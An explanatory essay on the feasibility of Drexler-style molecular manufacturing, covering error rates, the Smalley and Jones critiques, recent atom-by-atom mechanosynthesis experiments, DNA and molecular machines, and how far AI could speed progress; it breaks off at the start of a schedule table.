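In a popular account that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler gives an error rate of one in a trillion. At one operation per atom, about one in six of the micrometre-wide blocks would contain a mistake, and a kilogram of product would contain about 50 trillion. Most of these mistakes would be harmless in a structural rod, but one in the wrong place could jam a gear. Freitas and Merkle also report a figure of one in 10^15 for mature systems, at which about one block in 5,700 would contain a mistake. Radiation would keep breaking bonds after assembly, so the factory would also need spare machines and a way to bypass broken ones.

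An early machine could be much less reliable. Drexler's minimal design has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and it could tolerate an error rate as high as one in 100 million. At that rate, a copy would contain 0.2 errors on average, and about four in five copies would have none. High accuracy therefore matters most for large products.

Heat limits how fast the factory can run. Suppose it wastes one electronvolt for each carbon atom it adds to the product, a little over a quarter of the energy in a carbon-carbon bond. Making a kilogram in an hour would then give off about 2.2 kilowatts of heat, roughly the power of an electric kettle, which an ordinary cooling system could handle. Making it in a minute would give off heat at 60 times that rate, plus more from the extra friction of running faster.

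*Nanosystems* also makes a far bolder estimate, that coolant flowing through branching channels could remove about 100 kilowatts of heat from a cubic centimetre. This matters for Drexler's very dense mechanical computers, but the one-hour factory doesn't depend on it, so the manufacturing proposal wouldn't be undermined if the estimate were too high.

### Who builds the first machine?

A factory of this kind could make parts for another one, but nobody has built the first one. In the last chapter of *Nanosystems*, Drexler works backwards from the finished factory, looking at each stage for a simpler machine that could build the more advanced one. His plan starts with a simple machine that works in liquid, made either from medium-sized molecular blocks that self-assemble or from smaller blocks put together by a microscope tip fitted with a molecular tool. That machine would build another with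 an inert interior and diamond-like parts, which could then build bigger and better ones.

A microscope is a useful starting point because its tip already goes where the operator sends it, but it works slowly, one step at a time. At one atom a minute, the 20 million atoms of Drexler's minimal machine would take 38 years to place. At one atom a second, they would take about eight months if nothing went wrong. With one mistake in every thousand placements, the finished machine would contain 20,000 mistakes.

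Self-assembly can make trillions of copies at once, but the parts are soft. A protein arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre would have a typical positioning error of 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the length of the bond it was meant to form. Early machines would have to make up for this in some other way, such as by holding each molecule in a closely fitting pocket, as enzymes do. That works well for one reaction, but a new reaction may need a new pocket.

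Specialists disagree about which route is better. In the mid-2010s, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy interviewed five people who knew the field. Drexler, the physicist Richard Jones and the bioengineer Adam Marblestone favoured the soft route, though Jones doubted that soft machines could ever lead to hard ones, the step Drexler's plan depends on. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was more enthusiastic about microscopes. Drexler and Chris Phoenix thought that molecular manufacturing powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer.

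### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, attacked the idea of molecular manufacturing in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that a reaction involves about ten atoms in a tiny space, so a machine would need a finger to control each of them. Fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit, he said, and too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger and not come off.

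Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule already hold each other in place, so a tool can guide the whole molecule by one end. According to Rintamaki, Drexler answered that about three atoms in the small space would be enough, not ten. A tool can be as slender as a single carbon monoxide molecule attached to a microscope tip. On stickiness, Drexler cited experiments that had already placed individual atoms.

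The two men argued again in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, a December 2003 feature in *Chemical & Engineering News* introduced by Baum (2003). Drexler pointed to enzymes and to ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, as molecular machines that do precise chemistry without Smalley's fingers. According to the Foresight Institute, which promotes Drexler's ideas, Smalley then agreed that an assembler could use something like an enzyme or a ribosome as its tool. But Smalley argued that enzymes need water, which would rule out making many of the materials that industry uses. Drexler answered that his factory would position reactive molecules by machine, without enzymes or water. Smalley didn't believe that pushing molecules together could control how they react.

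Smalley's fingers argument fails as a general proof of impossibility, since ribosomes and microscope tips both do things it would forbid. His point about pushing molecules together is harder to dismiss, because a machine controls where a molecule goes, but the electrons of all the nearby atoms determine which bonds form. Drexler can answer this objection only one reaction at a time, by finding a tool and a surface that give the right product and almost never a wrong one. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate, but none of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the debate had settled whether molecular manufacturing is feasible.

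### Does biology show that it would work?

Living cells are full of molecular machines, which shows that sophisticated nanoscale machines are possible. In a debate at Nottingham in August 2005, which Moriarty helped to publish, one speaker cited as examples ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel, and a virus that attacks bacteria. Drexler argues that if evolution could build such machines from soft materials by blind trial and error, engineers working with diamond and designing deliberately should do much better.

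The physicist Richard Jones argues in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004) that this misreads biology. In water, drag affects a nanoscale object's motion far more than momentum does. Even a bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom. Water molecules constantly hit the object, shaking it and making its parts flex. Surfaces also attract each other so strongly at this scale that a tiny submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

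Cells use these conditions to their advantage. Random motion brings molecules to their partners, surface attraction holds them together, and proteins do mechanical work by changing shape. Richard Jones concludes that evolution has adapted life extremely well to physics at this scale, and that engineers should copy its methods. He doesn't think Drexler's rigid machines break any physical law, but he expects it to be very hard to achieve close tolerances while everything shakes, and to get surfaces to slide without sticking. He considers Drexler's approach the least likely to deliver results.

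Some of this doesn't apply to the factory in *Nanosystems*. Its interior would contain no water, so there would be no drag from liquid and no water molecules striking the parts. The parts would still vibrate, but the formula for thermal error already includes that. Drexler's answer on friction is that two hard surfaces can slide easily if their atomic bumps don't line up, because most of the forces between them cancel out. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* deals rigorously with Richard Jones's concerns about positioning, mechanosynthesis and errors.

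But to keep its interior dry, the factory must take in molecules from a liquid without letting in the liquid itself, which cells don't have to do. The friction calculation also assumes that both surfaces are very nearly perfect, and making them would require mechanosynthesis, which nobody has mastered. Biology therefore gives much better support to soft machines that work in water, such as ribosomes, than to hard ones that work in a vacuum, such as diamond arms.

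In 2005, Richard Jones listed six practical challenges for Drexler's approach. About twenty years later, in *The slow road to digital matter*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he sees little progress on them. Drexler's supporters tend to blame politics. Rintamaki writes that when the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative, almost all the money went to small-scale chemistry of the kind Smalley wanted. Jones replies that proving a Nobel laureate like Smalley wrong is a good way to build a career, and that American disputes did not constrain scientists in China.

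Both explanations could be partly right. Few people have worked directly on Drexler's designs, so decades without success are weaker evidence against them than they would be if many had. The reason for the slow progress matters a lot for forecasts about AGI, because AGI could easily make up for a lack of researchers but couldn't change how surfaces behave.

### The 2006 review

After a request from Congress, the US National Research Council examined molecular manufacturing in four pages of *A Matter of Size*, its 2006 report on the National Nanotechnology Initiative. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but didn't accept them as a reliable guide to what such factories could do. It concluded that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".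 The committee found Drexler's work hard to assess because it was neither ordinary science nor ordinary engineering, and recommended funding experiments that would connect with the theory.

Drexler calls the committee's recommendations favourable, which is fair regarding the experiments, but the review was inconclusive on feasibility. A four-page discussion that finds no error is also much weaker support than a detailed check would be.

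A report by Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, finding no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But it covered the question in only two pages and cited little more than the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. Much of its criticism also seemed to target Drexler's earlier idea of free-floating assemblers rather than the factory.

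### What is agreed, untested and disputed

Nobody in these debates has shown that a physical law forbids molecular manufacturing, and even Richard Jones doesn't claim that one does. The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed generally thought that some form of it was possible in principle. The formula for thermal error and the rule that smaller machines can complete more cycles per second are both standard physics.

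The performance figures (a million operations a second, one error in 10^15 and a kilogram an hour) all come from calculations about machines that don't exist, many of which haven't been designed in full detail. *Nanosystems* designs its arm largely as a set of solid shapes with approximate surfaces, without specifying every atom, and Rintamaki says that even the 4-million-atom version is not well understood. No known design for molecular manufacturing is complete down to the reactions that place each molecule.

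A harder disagreement is about how far the approach could extend. Moriarty thinks molecular manufacturing would work only with a limited range of materials. Drexler may not disagree, because he too discusses only a limited range. Richard Jones doubts that soft machines could lead to hard ones. According to *Nanotechnology* (1995), a page by a former believer who updated it in July 2026, even researchers whom Drexler inspired ended up working on wetter, messier and more chemical systems. Their choices suggest that soft systems are easier to start with, but can't show whether hard ones are achievable.

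## How close are laboratories to molecular manufacturing?

Laboratories can now bond atoms into place mechanically, but only in very small numbers. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes carbon structures built on a silicon surface two atoms at a time. The largest has 18 atoms, arranged in an X, while Drexler's minimal machine would need about 20 million. Chemists can make a trillion copies of an object much larger than the X at once by letting molecules assemble themselves in liquid. But these objects are soft, and the few artificial machines that do chemistry make very simple products.

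### Moving atoms with a microscope

In 1990, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM became the first people to arrange atoms one by one, dragging 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell the company's initials. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip about a nanometre above a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. Xenon sticks to nickel so weakly that they had to work at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero, to stop the atoms from moving out of place.

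Weakly attached atoms are easy to slide, so patterns of this kind can grow large. Rintamaki lists a rewritable memory from 2016 that held a kilobyte, about 8,000 bits, each stored as the position of a missing atom. But the work is slow. An AI-controlled microscope at Oak Ridge National Laboratory needed about 900 moves and more than 25 hours to arrange 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a honeycomb on copper, according to Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*. That is about 40 minutes per molecule. A machine part would also need much stronger bonds and couldn't be a single flat layer.

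In 2003, Oyabu and colleagues moved strongly bonded atoms by mechanical force alone. They used an atomic force microscope, which senses the force on its tip and doesn't need a current. At 78 K, they pressed the tip gently against a chosen atom in a silicon surface and pulled the atom out. They also showed that they could put a silicon atom into a gap. This was mechanosynthesis in Drexler's sense, and Rintamaki counts it among the most important experiments in the field. In 2008, Sugimoto and colleagues made patterns at room temperature by swapping atoms between the tip and the surface.

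Both methods depended on the last few atoms of the tip, which the experimenters couldn't choose. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues call this a longstanding problem in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). Many ways of preparing a tip involve touching it to the surface, which leaves a random arrangement of atoms at its end, so a reaction that works with one tip may not work with the next.

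Hydrogen lithography avoids part of this problem by using a gas to deliver the atoms. Researchers cover silicon with a single layer of hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, then use electrons from the tip to knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. When they let in a gas such as phosphine, it reacts only at the bare spots and leaves phosphorus there. Researchers have made single-atom transistors and quantum logic gates this way, so it is probably the most useful kind of atomic placement so far. But the gas molecules arrive in random orientations, and Barrera and colleagues note that truly atomic placement has worked with only a few molecules and elements, including phosphorus and arsenic. This isn't mechanosynthesis, because the tip determines where a reaction happens but doesn't hold the molecule that reacts.

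### Turning the microscope upside down

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, deals with the tip's unknown structure by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Normally a sharp tip scans a flat surface. In CBN's "inverted mode", tall molecules stand on a silicon sample, and a silicon pyramid with a flat top tens of nanometres across hangs above them. As the pyramid passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as an extremely fine tip and images the flat top. The flat top is also the workpiece, and the molecules are also the tools used to build on it.

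Each tool is a rigid cage of atoms on three legs. The cage has the same shape as the smallest unit of diamond's lattice, but a germanium atom replaces one carbon. Two more carbon atoms sit on top of the germanium atom, capped by an iodine atom. The operator finds a tool that gives a clear image and raises the voltage until the iodine comes off, which exposes a highly reactive carbon atom. The operator then lines up this carbon atom with the chosen spot, sets the voltage to zero, brings the pyramid and the tool together, and pulls them apart again. If nothing has reacted, the operator tries again 0.05 nanometres deeper.

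The tool's carbon bonds to the silicon when the two meet, so one of the bonds has to break when the tool is withdrawn. If the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, the two carbon atoms stay on the workpiece. If the silicon's own bonds break instead, the tool pulls out a silicon atom. The operator then images the spot with a fresh molecule to see what happened.

Success rates vary a lot between reactions. In the table below, the measurement in the first row comes from Barrera and colleagues, those in the next two rows from *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), and the rest from Cowie and colleagues.

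| Operation | Successes | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 4.4 K |
| Add two carbon atoms to bare silicon | 107 of 197 (54%) | 4 K |
| Remove one silicon atom with a purpose-built tool | 63 of 63, then 100 of 100 | 4 K, then 77 K |
| Add two carbon atoms at a prepared site | 184 of 197 (93%) | 4 K |
| Add two more beside them | 71 of 73 (97%) | 4 K |
| Lengthen one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 (92%) | 4 K |
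| Lengthen the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 (84%) | 4 K |

Preparing the workpiece raised the success rate for adding carbon from 54% to 93%. On bare silicon, the tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead, and the carbon that did transfer could settle in several positions. Cowie and colleagues covered the silicon with hydrogen, then removed just two hydrogen atoms, which left the carbon pair one obvious place to bond. Blue and colleagues redesigned the tool. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened its legs. With these changes, the tool removed a silicon atom every time and never left its carbon behind.

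Calculated bond strengths were a poor guide to the outcome. Cowie and colleagues calculated 5.20 electronvolts for the carbon-germanium bond and 5.14 for the carbon-silicon bond, so if anything the carbon should have stayed with the tool. In the experiments, it nearly always stayed on the silicon. CBN therefore had to find out by experiment whether its central reaction would work. This doesn't overturn the theory, because the calculated difference is tiny and the path along which the tool pulls away also matters.

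These error rates are still far too high for building a machine. Building two neighbouring chains of four carbon atoms requires the last four steps in the table to succeed one after another, which would happen about 70% of the time. At a success rate of about 93%, 100 placements in a row would all succeed only about once in 900 attempts. At the same rate, a machine of 20 million atoms, placed two at a time, would contain about 660,000 mistakes.

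Correcting mistakes would help, and Blue and colleagues have made a start. When a silicon atom came loose and stayed on the surface, they picked it up with another tool. Their 163 removals in a row without a failure are also encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be nearly 2%, whereas Drexler's minimal machine could tolerate only about one mistake in 100 million. Showing that a process was that reliable would take about 300 million placements without a mistake, or nearly 600 years of work at one a minute. Placement has to get much faster before anyone can measure error rates that low.

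CBN's structures are also nearly flat. The tallest carbon structure is a chain anchored to the silicon, made by adding a second pair of atoms to the first. Blue and colleagues have carved an L-shaped hollow about ten atoms in size by removing atoms. A gear or bearing would need many layers, each a sound base for the next.

Most of the work requires liquid helium and a vacuum more than a trillion times thinner than ordinary air. Carbon pairs stay unchanged for days or weeks at 4 K. The silicon-removing tool worked just as well at 77 K, which is much easier to maintain. Each tool works only once, either adding carbon or removing an atom, and the operator then moves to another molecule that chemists made beforehand. Barrera and colleagues cleaned the same silicon pyramid at least a dozen times by heating it to about 1,200 °C, but this would also destroy anything built on it.

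CBN identifies its products indirectly, by comparing microscope images with simulated images of possible structures. A used tool also gives a different image from a fresh one, which helps show what it has lost or gained. These clues agree well. But CBN has filed patents on parts of the work, and Blue and colleagues say the underlying data are not public because they are the company's intellectual property. Without the data, the results are harder for outsiders to check.

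### What became of diamond

Research on building diamond, the central material in Drexler's designs, has advanced much further in theory than in the laboratory. In 2008, Freitas and Merkle proposed a set of nine molecular tools for building it. According to their calculations, the tools could also make and recharge each other, so a complete set could sustain itself. As of 2024, Rintamaki knew of no published experiment that had directly followed up on this proposal.

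Around the same time, Moriarty won British public funding to test mechanosynthesis with an atomic force microscope. A 2012 paper from his group examined how the state of the tip affected what the microscope recorded on silicon. The group had faced the same uncertainty about the tip that CBN later tried to remove.

Freitas and Merkle now co-author the CBN papers. CBN's tools closely resemble the kind they proposed for diamond, with a diamond-like cage, a germanium atom and a pair of carbon atoms to deliver. But CBN builds on silicon, and its carbon forms short chains, not diamond. Silicon is more convenient because researchers have studied its surface in great detail and because a tunnelling microscope needs a surface that conducts electricity, which pure diamond does not. Experiments with carbon on silicon test some of the chemistry that diamond would require, but they do not show whether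 the tools could add layer after layer to a diamond surface.

### Machines that work in liquid

In DNA origami, a form of self-assembly, chemists fold a single strand of DNA about 7,000 units long into a chosen shape. They add many short strands that each bind to two separate parts of the long one and pull them together. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) lists boxes, gears and rotors among the results, and says that even a very small batch contains about 10^12 copies.

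A typical flat piece of DNA origami has about 200 points where chemists can attach a dye, a metal or an enzyme, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. The points are roughly 6 or 7 nanometres apart, more than 40 times the length of a carbon-carbon bond. Chemists know the order of the atoms along each strand, but the folded object is too soft to hold a molecule reliably over a particular atom. Shvydun and colleagues nevertheless describe this placement as atomically precise.

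DNA machines can move molecules, though. In 2018, a group at the Technical University of Munich built a DNA platform 55 nanometres wide with an arm 25 nanometres long. An electric field swung the arm between positions within milliseconds, and the arm could carry molecules and small particles over tens of nanometres. A microscope takes far longer to move a molecule. But all the arms in the same chamber follow the same field, so they can't do different jobs, and molecular manufacturing requires bonding molecules as well as moving them. In 2022, another Munich group reported a DNA motor that turns in a chosen direction under an alternating field.

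Smaller artificial molecules can form bonds in a programmed order. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a machine made of a molecular ring threaded onto a rod that carried three amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. As the ring moved along the rod, it pulled off each amino acid in turn and added it to a growing chain. About 10^18 of these machines worked at once and made milligrams of the product.

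Each machine took about 12 hours to add an amino acid, whereas a bacterial ribosome adds around 20 a second. The ring strips the rod as it goes, so each machine makes one short chain and then stops. The molecule does carry out a sequence of reactions, but conventional chemistry mostly determines the product, because the chemists had to load the amino acids onto the rod in the right order beforehand.

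In 2017 Leigh's group reported a machine that is easier to reprogram. It has an arm that carries a molecule between two sites, each of which steers the reaction differently. The chemists could favour any one of four products by choosing where the arm goes at each step. The four products contain the same atoms joined in the same order but have different shapes. Drexler's arm would have to choose among the vast number of sites on a growing surface.

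Proteins offer a wider range of parts, and AI is making them easier to design. In 2022, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported designed protein axles with ring-shaped rotors around them. The parts assembled themselves as planned in the test tube and in living cells, and electron microscope images showed the rotors at several different angles. But these assemblies have no motor. Heat turns the rotors randomly in either direction, so they can't drive another part.

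The ribosome is still the best programmable builder that works in liquid. It reads instructions from a strand of RNA, gets roughly one amino acid in a few thousand wrong, and makes the protein parts of new ribosomes. No artificial molecular machine comes close to combining these abilities. But a ribosome can only join amino acids into chains, so it can't directly make the stiff parts that Drexler's later machines would need.

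### Why the number of machines matters

Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10^23 atoms. A machine that placed one atom a second would need about 2 × 10^16 years to place them all, more than a million times the age of the universe.

Larger banks of microscopes wouldn't close this gap. A square metre of microscope tips spaced a hundredth of a millimetre apart would hold ten billion tips. If each tip placed one atom a second, assembling 12 grams would still take about two million years. If arms did all the placing in Drexler's factory, it would need about 14 quadrillion of them, each working a million times faster than these tips.

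Large numbers of Leigh's machines can make up for their slowness. One machine needs 12 hours to add an amino acid, but 10^18 of them together add more than 20 trillion a second. Chemists can make that many in bulk, like any other chemical. A stiff diamond arm can't be made that way with current chemistry, so something else would have to build it.

The remaining option is machines that build more machines. If one arm could make a second, and both could then make more, 54 doublings would produce about 18 quadrillion arms. Each doubling would have to be quick, and accurate enough that the copies work. Improving CBN's microscope could provide the first few arms, but an industry would depend on those arms being able to build more.

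### How much effort has gone into it

Progress has been slow partly because little effort has gone into it. In about 2015, when the US government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology, Open Philanthropy found no focused research programme aimed at molecular manufacturing. A few small non-profits worked on the subject, including the Foresight Institute, which had an income of about $814,000 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which had $2,194. Richard Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly.

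CBN's project alone was about that large. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), the government contributed 40 million of the project's 220 million Canadian dollars (roughly 170 million US dollars at the time). The company wanted to manufacture with atomic precision on a commercial scale, starting with nanoscale security features that forgers couldn't copy. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, reported that the project would take five years. CBN published its 18-atom X nearly seven years after the announcement.

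This is probably the best test so far of how much a lack of money was holding the field back. The funding clearly mattered, since Blue and colleagues' paper has nearly 60 authors and CBN has gone well beyond what small academic groups achieved in the previous two decades. But CBN didn't develop a commercial process on schedule, which fits Jones's view that the science itself is hard. CBN may have achieved more than it has published, and one company is a small sample.

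Few other groups are trying to build upwards with single atoms. Rintamaki mentions Moriarty's work and research at the University of California, Los Angeles, on moving gold atoms vertically. Many more researchers use hydrogen lithography or DNA origami, but most want better quantum devices, sensors or medicines, and have little reason to build a general-purpose factory. Their work could still supply useful parts and methods.

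The table compares what molecular manufacturing would require with the best demonstration by each route.

| Required capability | Microscope route | Machines in liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable bond formation | Cowie and colleagues added carbon pairs at prepared sites with 84–97% success; Blue and colleagues removed 163 silicon atoms without a failure | Leigh's machine joined amino acids in a set order, at about 12 hours each |
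| Three-dimensional building | Chains of four carbon atoms on silicon, and a hollow about ten atoms in size | DNA boxes and gears, which are large and complex but soft |
| Tool renewal | The operator moves to a fresh molecule after each reaction; nobody has recharged a used one | Chemists make new machines in bulk; Leigh's chain-building machine works once |
| Parallel operation | One tool at a time | About 10^18 machines, all doing the same job |
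| A machine that makes machine parts | None | No artificial one; natural ribosomes make the protein parts of other ribosomes |

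## How much could AI shorten the path to molecular manufacturing?

In AI Prospects, Drexler writes that AlphaFold and the generative models that followed it have removed the first big obstacle to molecular manufacturing, which was protein design. His 1981 plan started with designing proteins because a laboratory can make almost any protein once someone has specified its chain of amino acids. But for about forty years, chemists struggled to work out which chain would fold into the shape they wanted. He expects design to limit progress again at later stages, when the pace will depend on AI.

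But he adds that the chain of developments still to come "remains long". It starts with systems of many proteins working together and continues through several more generations of materials and devices. AI could greatly shorten this chain if most of the work in each generation is design, but it would help much less if most of it is finding out why a design that looked right has failed.

### Designing proteins

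Most of the new design programs use diffusion, which many image generators also use. During training, a neural network is given known protein structures with their atoms shifted at random, and learns to move the atoms back. To design a protein that binds to a chosen target, the program starts with a random cloud of atoms beside the target and applies the network repeatedly until the cloud becomes a plausible protein that fits. In many programs this produces only the protein's backbone, and a second network chooses amino acids that should fold into it. A third network, similar to AlphaFold, then predicts the structure from the amino acids alone. Designers discard the designs that don't match this prediction and send the best remaining ones to a laboratory, where cells make the proteins and researchers test whether they bind to the target.

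Before these methods, few designs worked. Researchers had to screen large numbers of candidates, and the successful ones usually bound too weakly and needed further rounds of improvement, according to *ProtDBench* (2026), a benchmark for design programs. In ByteDance's tests of its own program, *SeedProteo* (2025), between 70% and 80% of designs bound their targets, some of them extremely tightly. OpenAI's rate was about one in nine, but some targets are much harder than others and ByteDance tried only two, so the two results don't show a trend in either direction.

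Programs are still poor at predicting which of their protein designs will work. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 3,766 laboratory-tested binders in which the structure predictor's confidence predicted success with low precision, meaning that many of the designs it rated highly failed. This is a reason to be careful with benchmarks scored by software. In *From Surfaces to Volumes* (2026), a new training method raised the pass rate on one such benchmark, ProtDBench, from 27.6% to 32.2%, but nobody made those proteins.

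A higher success rate saves little time at this step. If one in nine designed proteins binds, testing 20 gives about a 90% chance that at least one will bind. If 75% bind, testing two gives slightly better odds. But a laboratory can make and test 20 proteins in parallel in roughly the same few weeks as two.

The success rate matters far more when many parts have to work together. Suppose a machine depends on ten designed contacts between proteins, each of which works or fails independently. If each contact has a one in nine chance of working, all ten would work in about one in 3.5 billion designs, compared with about one in 18 if each has a 75% chance. Engineers could test the contacts separately first, but better design would let them skip much of that testing and go straight to larger assemblies.

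Binding is also an easier goal than the one Drexler needs. A protein in a manufacturing machine would have to hold a reactive molecule within about 0.1 nanometres of the right place, let it react there and nowhere else, and then release the product. Natural enzymes do this, so it is possible for some reactions. But a binding test doesn't measure any of this, so even very good results leave most of Drexler's first generation untested.

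### Predicting how atoms will react

Drexler says existing software can easily model the machinery he has in mind. That is reasonable for a gear that only has to turn, because its bonds stay the same and a simulation can treat each one as a spring. Mechanosynthesis is harder to simulate because bonds break and form, which depends on the electrons.

Exact quantum calculations are possible only for the smallest systems, so chemists approximate. Their most common method, density functional theory (DFT), uses the overall density of electrons instead of tracking each electron separately. Its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a system ten times larger takes about a thousand times as long. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal says in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) that high-quality simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

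A learned force model is a neural network trained on the results of many such calculations. It estimates the energy and the forces from each atom's neighbours, and its computing time usually grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. Levine and colleagues (2025) published a training set of more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. On structures that resemble their training data, good models typically match DFT to within a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

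These simulations can also be very large. In 2023, Musaelian and colleagues used a learned model to simulate a virus shell in water with 44 million atoms, more than twice as many as in Drexler's minimal machine. It is harder to simulate long enough to follow one arm through an operation. Each step covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so an operation lasting a millionth of a second takes a billion steps. At an assumed hundred steps a second, that would take nearly four months. AI could avoid most of this computation by simulating this way only the atoms near the new bond and using simpler methods for the rest.

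Models that predict the forces between atoms have two weaknesses when simulating reactions. The first is that most of their training data usually comes from atoms near stable positions. Deng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used general-purpose models and found that they systematically underestimated energies and forces in less stable arrangements, such as surfaces, defects and atoms moving from one site to another. A little extra training data corrected much of this, so AI could probably fix it quickly.

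A learned model also reproduces the errors of the method that produced its data. Less computationally demanding forms of DFT often misjudge the energy barrier to a reaction by a few tenths of an electronvolt. The rate of a reaction depends roughly on exp(−E / kT), where E is the barrier and kT is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. An error of 0.1 electronvolts therefore changes the predicted rate about 50-fold, and an error of 0.3 changes it about 100,000-fold. Such predictions are too uncertain for a designer who needs a failure rate of no more than one in a trillion.

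Simulations of Freitas and Merkle's proposed diamond tools have disagreed about whether one of them would work. titotal describes an early paper from their project about a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The calculations gave a lower energy when the pair came away with the tool than when it stayed on the surface. In five simulated withdrawals of the germanium version, the pair stayed on the surface once, and with a silicon version it never did. More advanced simulations in a later paper predicted that the germanium tool would succeed every time. Nobody has done the experiment on diamond to settle the question.

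More accurate methods than DFT exist, but chemists mostly reserve them for systems of a few dozen atoms because the computation needed grows so steeply with size. A single placement may involve only that many atoms, so an AGI with plenty of computing power could plausibly predict the reaction very well if it knew where all the atoms started. In a laboratory it often wouldn't know, because the last few atoms of a microscope tip may be in an unknown arrangement or a stray molecule may have landed on the workpiece.

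### Software at the microscope

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, has handled some of this uncertainty. Leinen and colleagues (2020) gave a program control of a scanning probe microscope and had it peel single flat molecules out of a layer on silver. The microscope's tip held each molecule by one corner, and the contact broke if the tip lifted along the wrong path. The program had no data on the molecule's shape during the lift. It learned which paths worked from little more than whether the contact had held, which automated a job that had previously needed a person.

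In 2022, Chen and colleagues trained a program to move silver atoms across a silver surface. It learned what voltage, current and tip movement to use, and planning software chose the order of the moves. The AI-controlled microscope at Oak Ridge that arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules is a more recent system of this kind. These systems moved atoms or molecules that were already on the surface and only loosely attached to it. Su and colleagues (2024) came closer to chemistry, using neural networks to help decide where a tip should apply voltage to a molecule to form new bonds within it, but this still doesn't add material to a growing object.

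An AI operator would be very useful to a group like CBN because it could work through the night, recognise a damaged tool from its image and try a slightly different approach after each failure. But even a flawless operator wouldn't make the instrument fast. To finish the 600-year reliability test for Drexler's minimal machine in about a month, CBN would have to make a hundred placements a second. A thousand microscopes, each making one placement a minute, could finish it in seven months, so the bottleneck here is mostly the number of instruments.

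### What design leaves undone

The capabilities that laboratories still lack each have a part that AI could supply by thinking and a part that it probably couldn't.

| Missing capability | What design and simulation could supply | What needs instruments or trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable bond formation | Better tools, and reactions with a large energy difference between success and failure | Measuring rare failures and tracing their causes |
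| Three-dimensional building | An order of assembly in which each layer supports the next | Checking atoms that later layers have covered |
| Tool renewal | Reactions that reload a used tool | Showing that the same tool survives thousands of cycles |
| Parallel operation | Layouts and control software for many tips or machines | Making the tips alike and keeping them all working |
| A machine that makes machine parts | A complete parts list and the smallest workable first version | Building that version and getting it to run |

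Design may help most with the last row, because a better design can make the first machine much easier to build. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Drexler's sketch of a mechanical arm would have needed millions of atoms, while a later atom-by-atom design for a similar machine needed only 2,596. Placing two atoms at a time, building it would take about 1,300 placements. If any mistake ruined the machine, half the attempts would still succeed at an error rate of one in 1,900. CBN's best reaction has worked 163 times in a row, so one in 1,900 is a much nearer target than one in 100 million. The small machine would still need parts and shapes that nobody can make yet, and something to drive it.

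Drexler has also launched MSEP.one, free software for designing molecular machinery. *Drexler’s Nanotech Software*, a post about the launch, notes that persuading investors would require at least an outline of a path to commercial nanotechnology in the early 2030s. An AGI could write a detailed outline in an afternoon, but it would still have to guess the dates for the unfamiliar experiments.

Moriarty's attempt to work with diamond shows how an instrument's limits can stop a project that looks sound on paper. He told titotal that his group had abandoned the diamond work after ten months. Only one group seemed to have imaged the atoms of the surface in question, and without an image the experimenters couldn't tell whether a reaction had worked. Earlier calculations about the best tool for diamond didn't help with this problem. The group moved to silicon, where it used a probe tip to flip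 pairs of atoms back and forth.

AI might have saved those ten months. A system that had read every paper on imaging diamond could have recommended silicon from the start, and similar advice could prevent many failed attempts. But it couldn't have made the diamond surface visible, so if molecular manufacturing requires diamond, someone would have to invent a better way to see it. titotal guesses that any factories of Drexler's kind will use a material other than diamond.

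### An illustrative schedule

Nobody has published a full list of the steps, so the numbers below are assumptions. Suppose there are five generations of machines between today's laboratories and the first molecular factory, with four to ten hard problems in each. If work on each problem can't begin until the previous one is solved, that makes 20 to 50 serial steps. Each step includes any failed attempts before the problem is solved.

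| Serial steps | One week each | One month each | One year each | Average step that fits into three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
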